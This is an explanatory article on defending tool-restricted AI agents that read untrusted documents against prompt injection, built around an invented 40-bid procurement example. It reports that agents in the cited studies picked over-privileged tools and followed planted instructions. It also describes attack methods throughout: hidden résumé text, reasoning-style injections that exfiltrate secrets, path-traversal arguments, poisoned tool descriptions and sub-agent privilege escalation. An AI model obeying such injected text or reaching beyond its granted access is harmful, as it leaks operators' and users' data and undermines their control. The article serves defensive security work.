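# Tool-restricted AI agents that read untrusted documents

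## Agents, untrusted documents and prompt injection

A tool-restricted AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, requests information through a small set of functions called tools, and can do nothing else. People build such agents to read text that other people wrote, such as job applications, supplier bids, journal manuscripts, bug reports and web pages. Some of those writers benefit if the model reaches a particular conclusion, and a few will plant text in the document to make that happen. One response is to give the agent only a single reading tool, a fixed set of documents, and hard limits on steps, tokens and time. Ordinary software outside the model enforces these restrictions, so they hold however the model interprets a document.

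Restricting an agent's tools removes much of the danger, but it does little against documents that mislead the model without breaking any rule, and these cause most of the difficulty.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own turns text into more text. It cannot open a file or send an email. The program around it, the host, carries out requests that the model writes down. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same cycle sits at the centre of other agents:

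1. The host assembles a prompt from the operator's instructions, a description of each tool, and the user's request.
2. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers standing for entries in the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens one after another, and software converts these back into text.
3. The resulting text is either a final answer or a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments.
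4. After a tool call, the host runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt, and queries the model again with the longer prompt.
5. The cycle ends when the model writes an answer instead of another request.

A tool call is only text until the host acts on it. The host is therefore the natural place for every limit, since it can reject a call, shorten a result or end the run regardless of what the model writes.

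The prompt also keeps growing. In Codex the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, so a page the agent read at step 3 is still in the prompt at step 30, unless the host has cut or summarised the history in between. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call. The basic loop doesn't prevent this, so somebody has to add a limit.

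Some definitions of an agent require more than a loop. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) requires an agent to keep state across turns, carry out plans, and modify its environment through tools or by communicating with other agents. An agent that can only read does not meet the last condition. Many of the attacks in the survey, which covers 116 papers, depend on something a read-only agent lacks. For example, a hostile web page can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later, but only if the agent keeps memory between runs.

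### Why text in a document can act as an instruction

A model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the documents as one sequence. The programmer Simon Willison, who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, considers this the root of the problem. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he writes that everything gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens", and that models cannot reliably judge an instruction's importance by where it came from.

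Prompt injection is text in the material a model processes that makes the model depart from what its user or operator asked. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's entry separately so that the database can never interpret the entry as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent defence, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far and has no separate channel for commands.

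Providers label each part of a prompt with a role. Bolin lists four roles in decreasing order of priority: system, developer, user and assistant. Tool results have their own label, and providers train models to give them less authority. How much do these labels affect the way the model processes the text?

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured whether a model identifies the role of a text by its label or by its style. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the model's internal activations. Because the words were the same in every class, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. Passages from the model's own reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning under their correct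 label, 83% with every label removed, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as user text. The scores depended on the style of the passages, and the label made almost no difference.

A classifier trained on activations is indirect evidence, because it shows what the model represents but not how the model uses it. The rewording test in the same work is stronger evidence. When injected text imitated the target model's reasoning style, the model complied with harmful requests in 61% of attempts. When another model rephrased the same arguments without that style, compliance fell to 10%. Ye and colleagues also tested agents that had command-line access, a local file of secrets, and a web page to summarise. Plain hidden commands to upload the file succeeded 0–2% of the time for every model but one, which reached 26%. Adding imitation reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.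 The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well resist these particular texts. The low success rates for plain commands still deserve suspicion, because developers had the best chance to prepare for that attack.

In a direct injection the attacker types to the model, and in an indirect injection the attacker writes something that the model later reads on another person's behalf. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, use one term for both, but the difference matters a lot for an agent that reads documents, because its user is honest and the attack comes from the files. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They placed instructions in the hidden comments of a web page, opened the page beside Microsoft's Bing Chat, and changed how it behaved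 for the rest of the session. Bing Chat blocked some prompts when a user typed them but not when they came from a page. These demonstrations, on a GPT-4 system of early 2023, showed that indirect injection is possible but reported no success rates.

### What the attacker wants

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list four aims: unauthorised actions, theft of protected data, manipulation of the agent's reasoning or output, and exhaustion of its resources.

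The developers of Cline, an AI coding tool, used an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports. According to AgentWiki's *Lethal trifecta*, an attacker put instructions in the title of a report and went on to steal the credentials for publishing Cline's software packages. A malicious release followed. The agent could run arbitrary commands and reach secrets, neither of which it needed to sort bug reports.

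Exfiltration means sending private data to someone not entitled to it. Willison counted three exfiltration attacks on commercial products within a few weeks in mid-2025, against Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub's connector for agents, and GitLab's Duo chatbot. The GitHub attack needed only a public issue, which anybody could file. An agent that read the issue could then read the user's private code and publish it in a proposed change.

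Injected instructions can alter a model's output even when it has no tools. For example, a job candidate can hide a line of white text in a résumé that makes the screening model recommend them. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to give false summaries of search results, and they describe attacks that hide chosen sources from the user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a product recommender that reads customer reviews and writes an overview, a system they consider too simple to call an agent. A single planted review can still make the overview promote a product or discredit its rivals.

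An attacker can also aim to waste resources by putting text in a document that gives the model a long task to finish before it answers. This costs the operator money and keeps the user waiting. Greshake and colleagues warn that capping input length may not help, because a short instruction to repeat something can create a lot of work.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison calls the combination that makes exfiltration possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read an attacker's text, follow its instructions to find private data, and send that data out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, so Willison advises users to avoid the combination altogether and not to rely on products that claim to detect attacks.

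A read-only agent's job is to read untrusted content, so the design cannot remove that. It removes outside communication instead, and it removes most private data by fixing the set of documents in advance. Both removals need checking. A tool that fetches any web address looks like a reading tool, but every fetch sends a request to somebody's server, and the address can contain stolen data. Greshake and colleagues pointed this out in 2023, and it was still a problem in August 2026, when Willison (2026) reported that Ayush Paul had found a vulnerability in Claude's web-fetching tool. Willison had previously admired how carefully the tool was designed to prevent this. The fixed set of documents may also contain private data, if one outsider's files must be kept confidential from another.

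The trifecta describes only data theft. An attacker who wants the agent to reach a false conclusion needs just one of the three parts, untrusted content, which a document-reading agent always has.

### The threat model

The attacker writes some of the documents, or alters them before they reach the agent, but cannot change the host, its limits or the user's request. Flaws in the host, dishonest users and tampering with the model during training are also dangers, but they call for other defences.

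A prudent designer assumes that the attacker knows roughly how the agent works. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues observe that a candidate can match a résumé to the public job advertisement to ensure that a screening system retrieves it. A supplier can match a bid to a published tender in the same way, and can test the attack on a commercial model before submitting anything.

In the worst case, the injection also works and the model follows whatever instructions the hostile text contains. David C recommends assuming this when designing a system. He describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that a less privileged outsider can trick into using its privileges, and he wants fixed safeguards outside the model to limit what it can do. He also cites a rule of thumb from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from a party,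 its privileges should drop to that party's level.

### Forty bids

A buyer at a firm asks an agent to compare 40 one-page bids from suppliers. The agent's only tool is `read_page(bid_id)`, which returns the text of one bid, up to 2,000 tokens. Its answer consists of one of three labels for each bid and a 200-word summary. The host allows ten minutes and 60 model calls. Reading every bid once takes 40 calls and answering takes one, which leaves 19 for rereading.

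One supplier has added a paragraph to its bid, telling the agent to consult the firm's existing contracts and rank this bid first.

Suppose the model obeys and requests the contracts. The host refuses, because it has no tool that fetches contracts and `read_page` accepts only the 40 bid numbers. The agent has lost one model call. The refusal is worth logging, because attackers usually have to refine an attack, and David C suggests watching for failed tool calls as an early sign of one. The model then gives the hostile bid the best of the three labels and praises it in the summary. The host accepts this output because the label is one of the three and the summary is the right length. A run without the injection might have produced the same answer for a bid that deserved it.

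The set-up also breaks the rule about privileges. No supplier may read its rivals' bids, but the agent reads all 40 in one growing prompt. The hostile paragraph is therefore in the same prompt as the rivals' prices, and it stays there while the model judges every later bid.

The example is invented, and there is little hard evidence from real procurement. Washington Technology's *Disclosure for thee but not for me* (2026), an opinion piece, recounts a US bid protest from early 2026 in which a company alleged that an agency had let generative AI do the evaluation. The company dropped the argument for lack of evidence. Belden, writing for the consultancy UpperEdge, says there is no evidence that the major systems integrators are hiding malicious prompts in their proposals. He instead expects bidders to tune their documents to whatever machine scores them. Such tuning would be harder to police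 than a hidden prompt, and the agent's limits would not prevent it.

The table shows the attacker's four aims alongside the limits in the example. The host permits only the calls on the allow-list.

| Attacker's aim | In the bids example | Limit that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | Emailing a supplier, changing a record | An allow-list with `read_page` as its only entry |
| Exfiltration | Passing contracts or rivals' prices to a supplier | `read_page` reaches only the 40 bids and contacts no outside server |
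| Altered output | Putting the hostile bid first | Three labels and a 200-word summary, which restrict the form of the answer but not its truth |
| Wasted resources | Rereading pages to no purpose | 60 model calls, 2,000 tokens per page, ten minutes |

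## The tool allow-list: deciding what the agent can call

The agent in the bids example could not fetch the firm's contracts because the host's list of permitted tools had one entry, `read_page`. Such an allow-list takes little code to write, but it is harder to decide what belongs on it and to stop it from growing later.

### Enforcing the list

The operator fixes the list before the agent reads any untrusted text, so no document can add to it. The host then uses the list in two places. It describes only the listed tools to the model, and it checks every call the model writes before it runs anything. The part of the host that does this checking is the dispatcher:

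```
# At the start of the run, before the agent reads any document
ALLOWED = frozen { "read_page": (read_page, argument must be one of the 40 bid numbers) }
prompt  = operator_instructions + user_request + descriptions_of(ALLOWED)

# Each time the model requests a tool
function dispatch(model_text):
    call = parse(model_text)              # the host's own copy
    if call is malformed:                 return refuse_and_log(call)
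    if call.name is not in ALLOWED:       return refuse_and_log(call)
    run, argument_rule = ALLOWED[call.name]
    if call.arguments break the rule:     return refuse_and_log(call)
    return run(call.arguments)
```

The tool name in a call has to match the allow-list exactly, because a dispatcher that guesses the nearest match can run a tool that isn't on the list. If the check hits an error, the host has to refuse the call. The host parses the call once and runs the copy it checked. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks tool calls just before they run, uses the same precaution. Its host stores the arguments first, and every later step reads the stored copy instead of a value the agent could still change.

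Leaving a tool out of the prompt hides it from the model but does not disable it. Suppose the buyer's firm runs several agents on one host, and one of them has a tool called `get_contract` that is left out of the bid-reading agent's prompt. A supplier who has guessed the tool's name, or seen it in the software's public documentation, writes a call to it into a bid, complete with arguments, and the model copies the call. A dispatcher that looks names up among all the tools installed on the host will run `get_contract`, while one that looks only in `ALLOWED` will refuse. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) studies a defence that works by hiding tools, and it explicitly assumes that the host will run only the visible tools, even when the model names another tool or sends a malformed request.

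An instruction such as "never use `get_contract`" enforces even less, because it only adds a sentence to the text the model reads, and no program acts on it. Role labels had little effect on the models that Ye and colleagues studied, so the operator cannot count on the model to follow this sentence over the supplier's.

A host could show the model every tool and refuse calls to the unlisted ones. This would be just as safe but wasteful, because the model would make calls that are bound to be refused and the extra descriptions would take up room. In Iyer and Babu's simulation, describing all 100 tools at every step took about 22 times as many tokens per task as describing only the few that their method exposed.

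### Where the design comes from

Computer security researchers had worked out most of this by 1975. In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks a program's attempts to use resources. He required that the program be unable to tamper with the monitor, that the monitor run on every attempt, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

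A dispatcher can meet all three requirements, but it is easy to break them by accident. If the agent has a tool for writing files and the allow-list is in a file it can write to, the agent can edit its own permissions. If a plug-in calls a tool without going through `dispatch`, that call isn't checked. The size requirement also applies to the tools, because a bug in `read_page` can defeat the restriction even if the dispatcher checks the tool's name correctly.

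Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out design principles for protection systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Three of them lead almost directly to a short allow-list:

- **Least privilege:** a program should have only the privileges it needs for its job. An agent that compares bids needs to read bids.
- **Fail-safe defaults:** the system should refuse whatever nobody has expressly permitted. A list of forbidden tools does the reverse. It might block `send_email` and miss `forward_email`, or a `share_file` tool that somebody installs next month.
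- **Economy of mechanism:** the protection should be simple enough to inspect line by line.

A language model is a poor reference monitor by these standards. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that a monitor that correctly denies access 99% of the time still lets an attacker through 1% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. They add that nobody can currently prove that a model will always apply a policy, whereas people have proved such properties of conventional software.

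Norman Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) explains what goes wrong when a program has more authority than the person it is serving. A compiler on a commercial time-sharing system had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose where the compiler wrote its debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. It had permission to write to that file even though the user didn't, and it had no way to match each file name to the permission that applied to it.

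Like the compiler, an agent that reads documents gets its permissions from the operator, but the names of things to act on can come from a stranger's file. An allow-list reduces the permissions the agent can misuse if it confuses the two sources, but it doesn't make the model any better at telling them apart. The bid-reading agent can't misuse `get_contract` because it doesn't have that tool, but it can still follow an instruction in one supplier's bid to read another supplier's bid.

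### How a short list becomes a broad one

The number of entries on an allow-list is a poor guide to what an agent can do. A command shell is one tool, but it can read, delete and upload files, install software and start other programs. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the agents that uploaded a file of secrets did so through a shell, and an allow-list whose only entry is `run_shell` would have approved every call. General-purpose tools for running Python, querying a database, requesting any web address or operating a browser raise the same difficulty. Christodorescu and colleagues note that rules about clicks and keystrokes make little sense, because the same click can open a page or confirm a payment.

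A useful test for each tool is to ask what the most harmful call it accepts would do. The worst call to `read_page(bid_id)` returns the wrong bid. For a shell, the question has no short answer, so the operator should replace it with narrower tools.

A wildcard can permit tools that didn't exist when the operator approved the list. For example, `files.*` permits every tool whose name starts with `files.`, including a `files.delete` added in a later update. The host can prevent this by expanding each wildcard into explicit names when the operator approves the list, and then refusing names that appear later. Wildcards for shell commands are worse because a command can do more than its name suggests. Permission to run anything that begins with `find` lets the agent delete files and start other programs as well as search.

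A tool that starts another agent can also let the parent agent bypass its list. If the sub-agent has a wider set of tools, the parent can ask it to do what the parent's own list forbids. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a confused deputy attack and compares it to one on Android phones, where an app without permission to see the user's location obtained it through the system settings app. Copying the parent's tools to the sub-agent by default is also risky, because a sub-agent created only to read a suspicious file could then send email if the parent can. A safe rule is to give a sub-agent only the tools that are on both the parent's list and an explicit list of its own.

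Tool labels need the same suspicion. A tool's author usually writes its "read-only" label, so a host that permits every tool with that label lets the author decide what the agent may do. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, instead classified 69 tools by hand. He found 44 that only read the user's own data, 24 that wrote or sent something, and one, `get_webpage`, that reads but can also leak data. When his checks let the 44 local reads through automatically, the estimated rate of successful attacks stayed at 2.0%. When he let `get_webpage` through as well, it rose to 5.8%. Shavit works for a security vendor and derived these figures from old logs, but the comparison shows how much one overly permissive label can raise the rate of successful attacks.

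A tool's description is itself a risk, because the host puts it in the prompt. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the description has to influence the model, or the model could not learn to use the tool. A hostile author can exploit this influence. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) examines an attack that changes the descriptions of tools the task doesn't require, leading the agent to make harmful calls to other tools. Models differed widely in how they responded to the attack. Because the poisoned tool never has to run, blocking it at the dispatcher would not help if its description were already in the prompt.

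Reviewing a tool before installing it removes some of this danger but cannot remove all of it. Li and colleagues show why with an email tool whose code sends whatever text the model supplies. The tool's instructions tell the model to fill in a fixed template in the honest version and to copy in a password in the hostile one. The code and the interface are identical, so a reviewer who looks only at those cannot tell the two versions apart. The difference becomes visible when the model has written a message, so Li and colleagues check each call immediately before it runs and compare it with permissions drawn only from the user's authenticated request.

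An operator who writes both `read_page` and its description avoids most of these problems until someone adds a tool from elsewhere.

### Letting a model write the list

A firm that compares bids every month can write the list once, but a general assistant gets a different request every few minutes, and the right permissions change with each one. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on a particular issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything in GitLab. No person could prepare a list for every such request, so researchers have tried having a model do it.

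*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the benchmark that most of this work uses. It simulates an office suite, Slack, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 tasks for the agent and 27 goals for the attacker. Pairing tasks with goals in the same setting gives 629 attack cases. Code then checks the simulated accounts to determine whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was met, so an injection cannot affect the scoring.

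One defence they tested was a tool filter. Before the agent reads any data, the model picks the tools it will need for the user's request, and the agent runs with only those. With GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, attackers achieved their goal in 47.7% of cases without the filter and 7.5% with it. The filter worked because most of the user's tasks required only reading, while most of the attacks required sending or changing something.

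The filter cannot help when the task and the attack require the same tools, as they did in 17% of cases. It also has trouble when the choice of the next tool depends on an earlier result. Debenedetti and colleagues describe another weakness that the benchmark did not test. If the user gives the agent several tasks in one conversation, an injected instruction can tell the agent to wait for a later task that allows the tool the attack needs.

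Later tests confirm that the filter protects the agent but differ on how much it hinders the agent's work. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) reran the filter on all four settings. *NOMOS* (2026) tested it on one setting, whose 16 tasks and 144 attack cases match AgentDojo's banking setting. Shavit recalculated results for 76 of the tasks from the original GPT-4o logs. The percentages for all 97 tasks come from adding up the results for each setting.

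| Test | Tasks | Attack success with the filter | Tasks solved without attack, no defence | Tasks solved without attack, with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | 76, all settings | 6.5% | 67.1% | 69.7% |
| *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* | 97, all settings | 8.1% | 82.5% | 70.1% |
| *NOMOS* | 16, bank | 11.8% | 79.2% | 58.3% |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of setting. The bank setting also did badly in the 2025 test. The agent solved 11 of its 16 tasks with the filter and 14 without, and 15% of attacks still succeeded with the filter on, the highest rate of the four settings. Stealing money requires the same payment tool as paying a bill, so the filter can't remove the tool to stop the attack without also breaking the task. Shavit's figures show no loss, but they cover only one model from 2024.

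*NOMOS* also gives a rough comparison between a tool list chosen by a model and rules written beforehand. Its system turns written policies into checks on every call. Without an attack, these checks lowered the share of tasks solved by 8.3 percentage points, compared with 20.8 for the tool filter, and no injection reached its goal in the same test. The result is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence for written rules because *NOMOS* tested its own system in one small setting, and its checks examine each call while the filter decides once per task.

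A model-written list is also weaker because somebody else's text can influence it. *Les Dissonances* (2025) tested the AgentDojo filter against hostile tools designed to collect data from other tools or corrupt their results. The filter removed many of them and did better than any other defence in the test. But when the attackers added a sentence to a tool's description saying that the tool was necessary for the task, the attacks succeeded about as often as they did with no filter. The filter also made plain mistakes, such as removing the search engine when asked for stock prices. When Debenedetti and colleagues tested their version of the filter, the tools were trustworthy and only the data was hostile, so the test could not reveal the filter's weakness to hostile tool descriptions.

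A person can also write a bad list, as the Cline developers did when they gave a bug-sorting agent a shell. But a person's list stays the same from one run to the next, colleagues can review it, and no document or tool description affects what is on it.

### Choosing a stronger tool than the task requires

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model will choose a more limited tool when a broader one can also do the job, with no attacker involved. It used 544 simulated scenarios, each with a task and six tools. Three tools had narrow permissions and three had broad ones, but any of the six could complete the task alone. For instance, a question about a meeting could go to a tool that reads the calendar or to one that opens the user's whole workspace, including email and files. Two models and then human reviewers checked that the narrow tools were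 sufficient. During the test, narrow tools sometimes returned a temporary fault such as a connection error.

The researchers counted a scenario as over-privileged if the model used a broad tool within five turns while a narrow one was still untried. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did it in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

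Faults made the behaviour more common. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. How serious this is remains debatable, because a person who has seen two connection errors might also try something different, and it counts as a failure in the test only because the third narrow tool would have worked. The results suggest that an attacker who can make the narrow tools fail could push an agent toward the broad ones, although Yang and colleagues did not test that.

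Training a model to refuse harmful requests did little to reduce its preference for over-privileged tools. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Instructions in the prompt to prefer limited tools helped, but less so once tools had begun to fail. Training aimed at this behaviour helped more, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%. Removing the broad tools from the list would bring the rate to zero for any model, and the narrow tools were always enough in these scenarios.

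### Exposing a tool only at the step that requires it

A list can also change during a run. An agent that must eventually send an email doesn't need the sending tool while it is still reading the inbox. Iyer and Babu call their version of this risk-aware causal gating. The host keeps a set *s* of established facts. Each tool has a set *R* of facts it requires before it can run, and each risky tool also has a set *α* of facts that count as authorisation, such as the user having confirmed the recipient. The host offers a risky tool only when *s* contains every fact in *R* and *α* and the tool is the next step on the host's chosen path to the goal.

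To choose that path, the host adds up the cost of the steps and a penalty for risk:

score = number of steps + *λ* × total risk

A read counts 0 towards the risk, a reversible change counts 1, and an action such as sending, deleting or paying counts 4. The operator sets *λ*, and a higher value makes the host take a longer route to avoid a dangerous tool. At *λ* = 0.5, the host kept choosing short, risky routes that it then refused to authorise, and half of the tasks that required authorisation failed. None of these tasks failed at the default of *λ* = 2.

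Iyer and Babu tested the method on their own tasks with 100 simulated tools. They used a scripted agent that obeyed any injected instruction if it could see the tool required, a fair representation of the worst case. When every tool was visible, all the injections succeeded. When the host showed only the next tool the task required, without considering risk, 25% succeeded. When the host also applied the authorisation rule, none did. Tests with seven real language models gave the same results for these two restricted setups, 25% and zero.

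That uniformity partly reflects the test's design. The 25% is the share of test tasks, 20 out of 80, that the researchers had built with a dangerous shortcut. Their software also forced the models to pick a tool where the service allowed it, so a model that was shown mainly a dangerous tool may have had little chance to decline. The zero follows from the rule itself, because an agent cannot call a tool that the host will not run. A more informative test let the injected text create the authorisation facts, and the success rate went back to 25%. The protection therefore depends on who can add facts to *s*. A host that accepts "the recipient is confirmed" from the body of an email lets whoever wrote the email decide what the agent can call.

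Gating tools is useful when the same agent must both read and act. If an agent's only tool reads a fixed set of pages, there is no other tool to withhold. CaMeL is an alternative design for agents that do both, and it keeps untrusted data from influencing which actions the agent takes.

### What a fixed list leaves undone

Shavit's experiment gives the clearest estimate of how often an allow-list blocks legitimate work when its author has to guess which tools the agent will need. He had GPT-5.2 write a list for each AgentDojo task from only the user's request and the tool descriptions, then replayed the logs of the older GPT-4o agent against those lists. The lists averaged about four tools out of the 11 to 28 available. They cut the rate of successful attacks from 45.7% to 10.2%, but blocked at least one legitimate call in 16.2% of the harmless tasks. Most of these blocks were hard to avoid,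 because in about 15% of the tasks the agent had used a tool that GPT-5.2 had no clear reason to include based on the request.

Replaying logs distorts both figures because a real agent might find another way to carry out the attack or finish the task after the list blocks a call. Shavit tried to settle this with live runs of GPT-5.2, but the undefended model followed none of 20 injections, so the list had nothing to prevent. Those runs used a well-known attack from 2024 and do not show how the model would respond to a new one.

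Permitting all the local reads halved the share of blocked tasks, to 8.8%, and attacks succeeded no more often at the step that did the harm. This suits an assistant that works with its user's own files. It would be a mistake for the bid-reading agent, because one supplier should not be able to reach other suppliers' prices.

A list written for one recurring job should block less, since its author can watch the job a few times and add what is missing. Some requests will still fall outside it. For example, one of the 40 bids may refer to a certificate in a public register, which an agent with only `read_page` cannot look up. The model might then accept the supplier's claim, and the buyer would not know that nobody had checked it. The operator can instruct the model to report such gaps, but nothing forces the model to comply. It is more dependable for a person to fetch the register entry and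 add it to the fixed set of documents before the next run.

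## The read tool: limiting what it can reach and what a request reveals

An allow-list whose only entry is `read_page` is no safer than `read_page` itself. The tool might return a document that the agent should never see, and its requests might leak information. An operator can prevent both by copying the documents before the run and having the model pick from the copies by number.

### Fixing the documents in advance

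Before the host in the bids example sends the model anything, it makes a snapshot, a private copy of the 40 bids as plain text. During the run, `read_page` only looks up entries in that copy:

```
# Before the run, with no model involved
snapshot = empty table
for each of the 40 bids the buyer selected:
    text = extract_text(bid)              # no network access
    if extraction failed:                 stop and ask the buyer
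    if tokens(text) > 2000:               stop and ask the buyer
    snapshot[next_bid_number] = text
freeze snapshot and record a hash of each entry

# Each time the model calls the tool
function read_page(bid_id):
    if bid_id is not a key in snapshot:   return refuse_and_log(bid_id)
    return snapshot[bid_id]
```

A bid number is an opaque identifier, with no information about the file's location or name. The host compares it with 40 known keys and never has to interpret it. The numbers don't need to be secret, because the host refuses every other string. Using them also keeps file names out of the prompt, which matters because suppliers choose those names and can put an injection in one as easily as in a paragraph.

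The request for the firm's contracts therefore fails even if the supplier words it carefully. A supplier who knows that `read_page` is the only tool could get the model to call `read_page("../contracts/current.pdf")`, where the two dots mean "go up one folder". The dispatcher accepts the tool's name but rejects the argument because it isn't one of the 40 numbers. The host never searches for the file, so the refusal doesn't reveal whether the file exists.

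Copying the bids first also stops anyone from changing them after a check. If the agent read live files from a shared folder, a supplier with access to it could let the buyer's staff inspect a clean version, then replace it before the agent ran. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The swap is easier with web pages, because a server can send one text to a person's browser and another to an agent. With a snapshot, the buyer and the agent see the same text. An auditor can detect any later change using the hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from each entry. The snapshot still contains the hostile paragraph from the original.

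Extracting the text early catches broken files before they can disrupt a run. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a report by the security firm PromptArmor on Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, describes a plain text file with a `.pdf` extension. After the agent tried to read it once, every later exchange in the conversation produced an error. The extraction step should run without network access, because a word-processor file can link to an image on the supplier's server, and loading that image would let the supplier see when the firm opened the bid.

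The limit of 2,000 tokens per result keeps one supplier from filling the model's context window. Checking each bid's length before the run lets the buyer split a long bid into numbered pages or send it back. If the host instead silently cut long bids during the run, a supplier could put attractive terms on the first page and penalty clauses after the cut, and the model would compare part of that bid with the full text of the others.

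The program behind `read_page` should have credentials only for the snapshot, so that a mistake in the lookup code could expose the wrong bid but not a contract. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a similar arrangement for Claude Cowork. The user's credentials stay in the computer's keychain, and the virtual machine running the agent's code gets a token with reduced permissions that lasts for one session.

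In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine work, and the employee pasted it into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Its set-up steps included a request to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and network traffic could have stopped the theft.

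### Checking paths and addresses instead

Many reading tools accept a path, such as `bids/acme.txt`, or a web address. The host must then check whether an arbitrary string refers to something permitted, even though the same location can be written in many ways.

The simplest check is whether a path starts with `bids/`. The path `bids/../contracts/current.pdf` passes, and the operating system follows the two dots out of the folder. A check for `bids` without the slash also accepts a neighbouring folder called `bids_internal`. The host can convert each path to its final form before checking it, but it has to decode everything that later software will decode. Otherwise an attacker can write the dots in an encoding that only the later software decodes.

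A symbolic link is a file that points to another location. If a supplier submits an archive containing a link called `appendix.txt` that points to the contracts folder, the path looks normal. Anthropic warns that the host must resolve links before it validates a path, because otherwise a link inside a permitted folder can lead outside it. Even then, somebody who can replace the file between the check and the read could still bypass the check.

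Web addresses are also hard to check. Text before an @ sign in an address is a user name, so an address can begin with a permitted site's name and lead to a different site. A rule that accepts host names ending in `firm.example` also accepts `otherfirm.example`. A permitted server can redirect the host to a different address, so the host has to repeat its check at every redirect.

Opening a file can cause code to run as well as return the file's text. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let an attacker's code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, a downloaded software project contained a settings file with a command to run at startup. Claude Code read the settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so the command ran before the user could answer. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by having Claude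 Code read project settings only after the user accepts.

The boundary around an agent's files can also fail. OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026) describes an exploit that let Cowork reach login keys and cloud credentials elsewhere on the user's computer. It estimates that about 500,000 users were exposed before Anthropic addressed the problem, but the summary is labeled "AI generated" and deserves some caution.

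Looking up one of 40 keys avoids nearly all of these errors, because the host has no path to resolve and no address to follow. The main exception is `extract_text`, which still has to parse untrusted files. The operator should run it in isolation, with access only to the file it is converting.

### How much argument checks help

When a tool has to accept free-form arguments, the quality of the check matters a great deal. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared four checkers of increasing strictness. The study used 13 tasks for an agent with 12 simulated tools, five that read and seven that change or send something. It also tried 33 variants of attack calls, each of which would have caused an unauthorised effect if the host had run it. The variants included path traversal, misleading addresses and extra recipients slipped into a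 list.

A tool allow-list alone admitted 27 of the 33 attack variants. Naive argument checks admitted 18, and hardened checks admitted 6. The strictest checker admitted one. It combined a rule on where confidential data may go with task-bound capabilities, which permit only the specific calls that the user's request authorises. The researchers ran each checker's code directly on the attack calls, without a language model.

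They also ran the 13 tasks with two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 156 attack attempts for each model and defence. The last column of the table comes from a simulation of an attacker who can try up to 25 times, vary the arguments and remember which versions the checker blocked.

| Check | Attack variants admitted, of 33 | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen2.5-7B | Simulated persistent attacker |
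|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 66% | 86% | 100% |
| Tool allow-list | 27 | 42% | 67% | 85% |
| Naive argument checks | 18 | 10% | 21% | 85% |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 9% | 22% | 31% |
| Task-bound capabilities | 1 | 1% | 8% | 8% |

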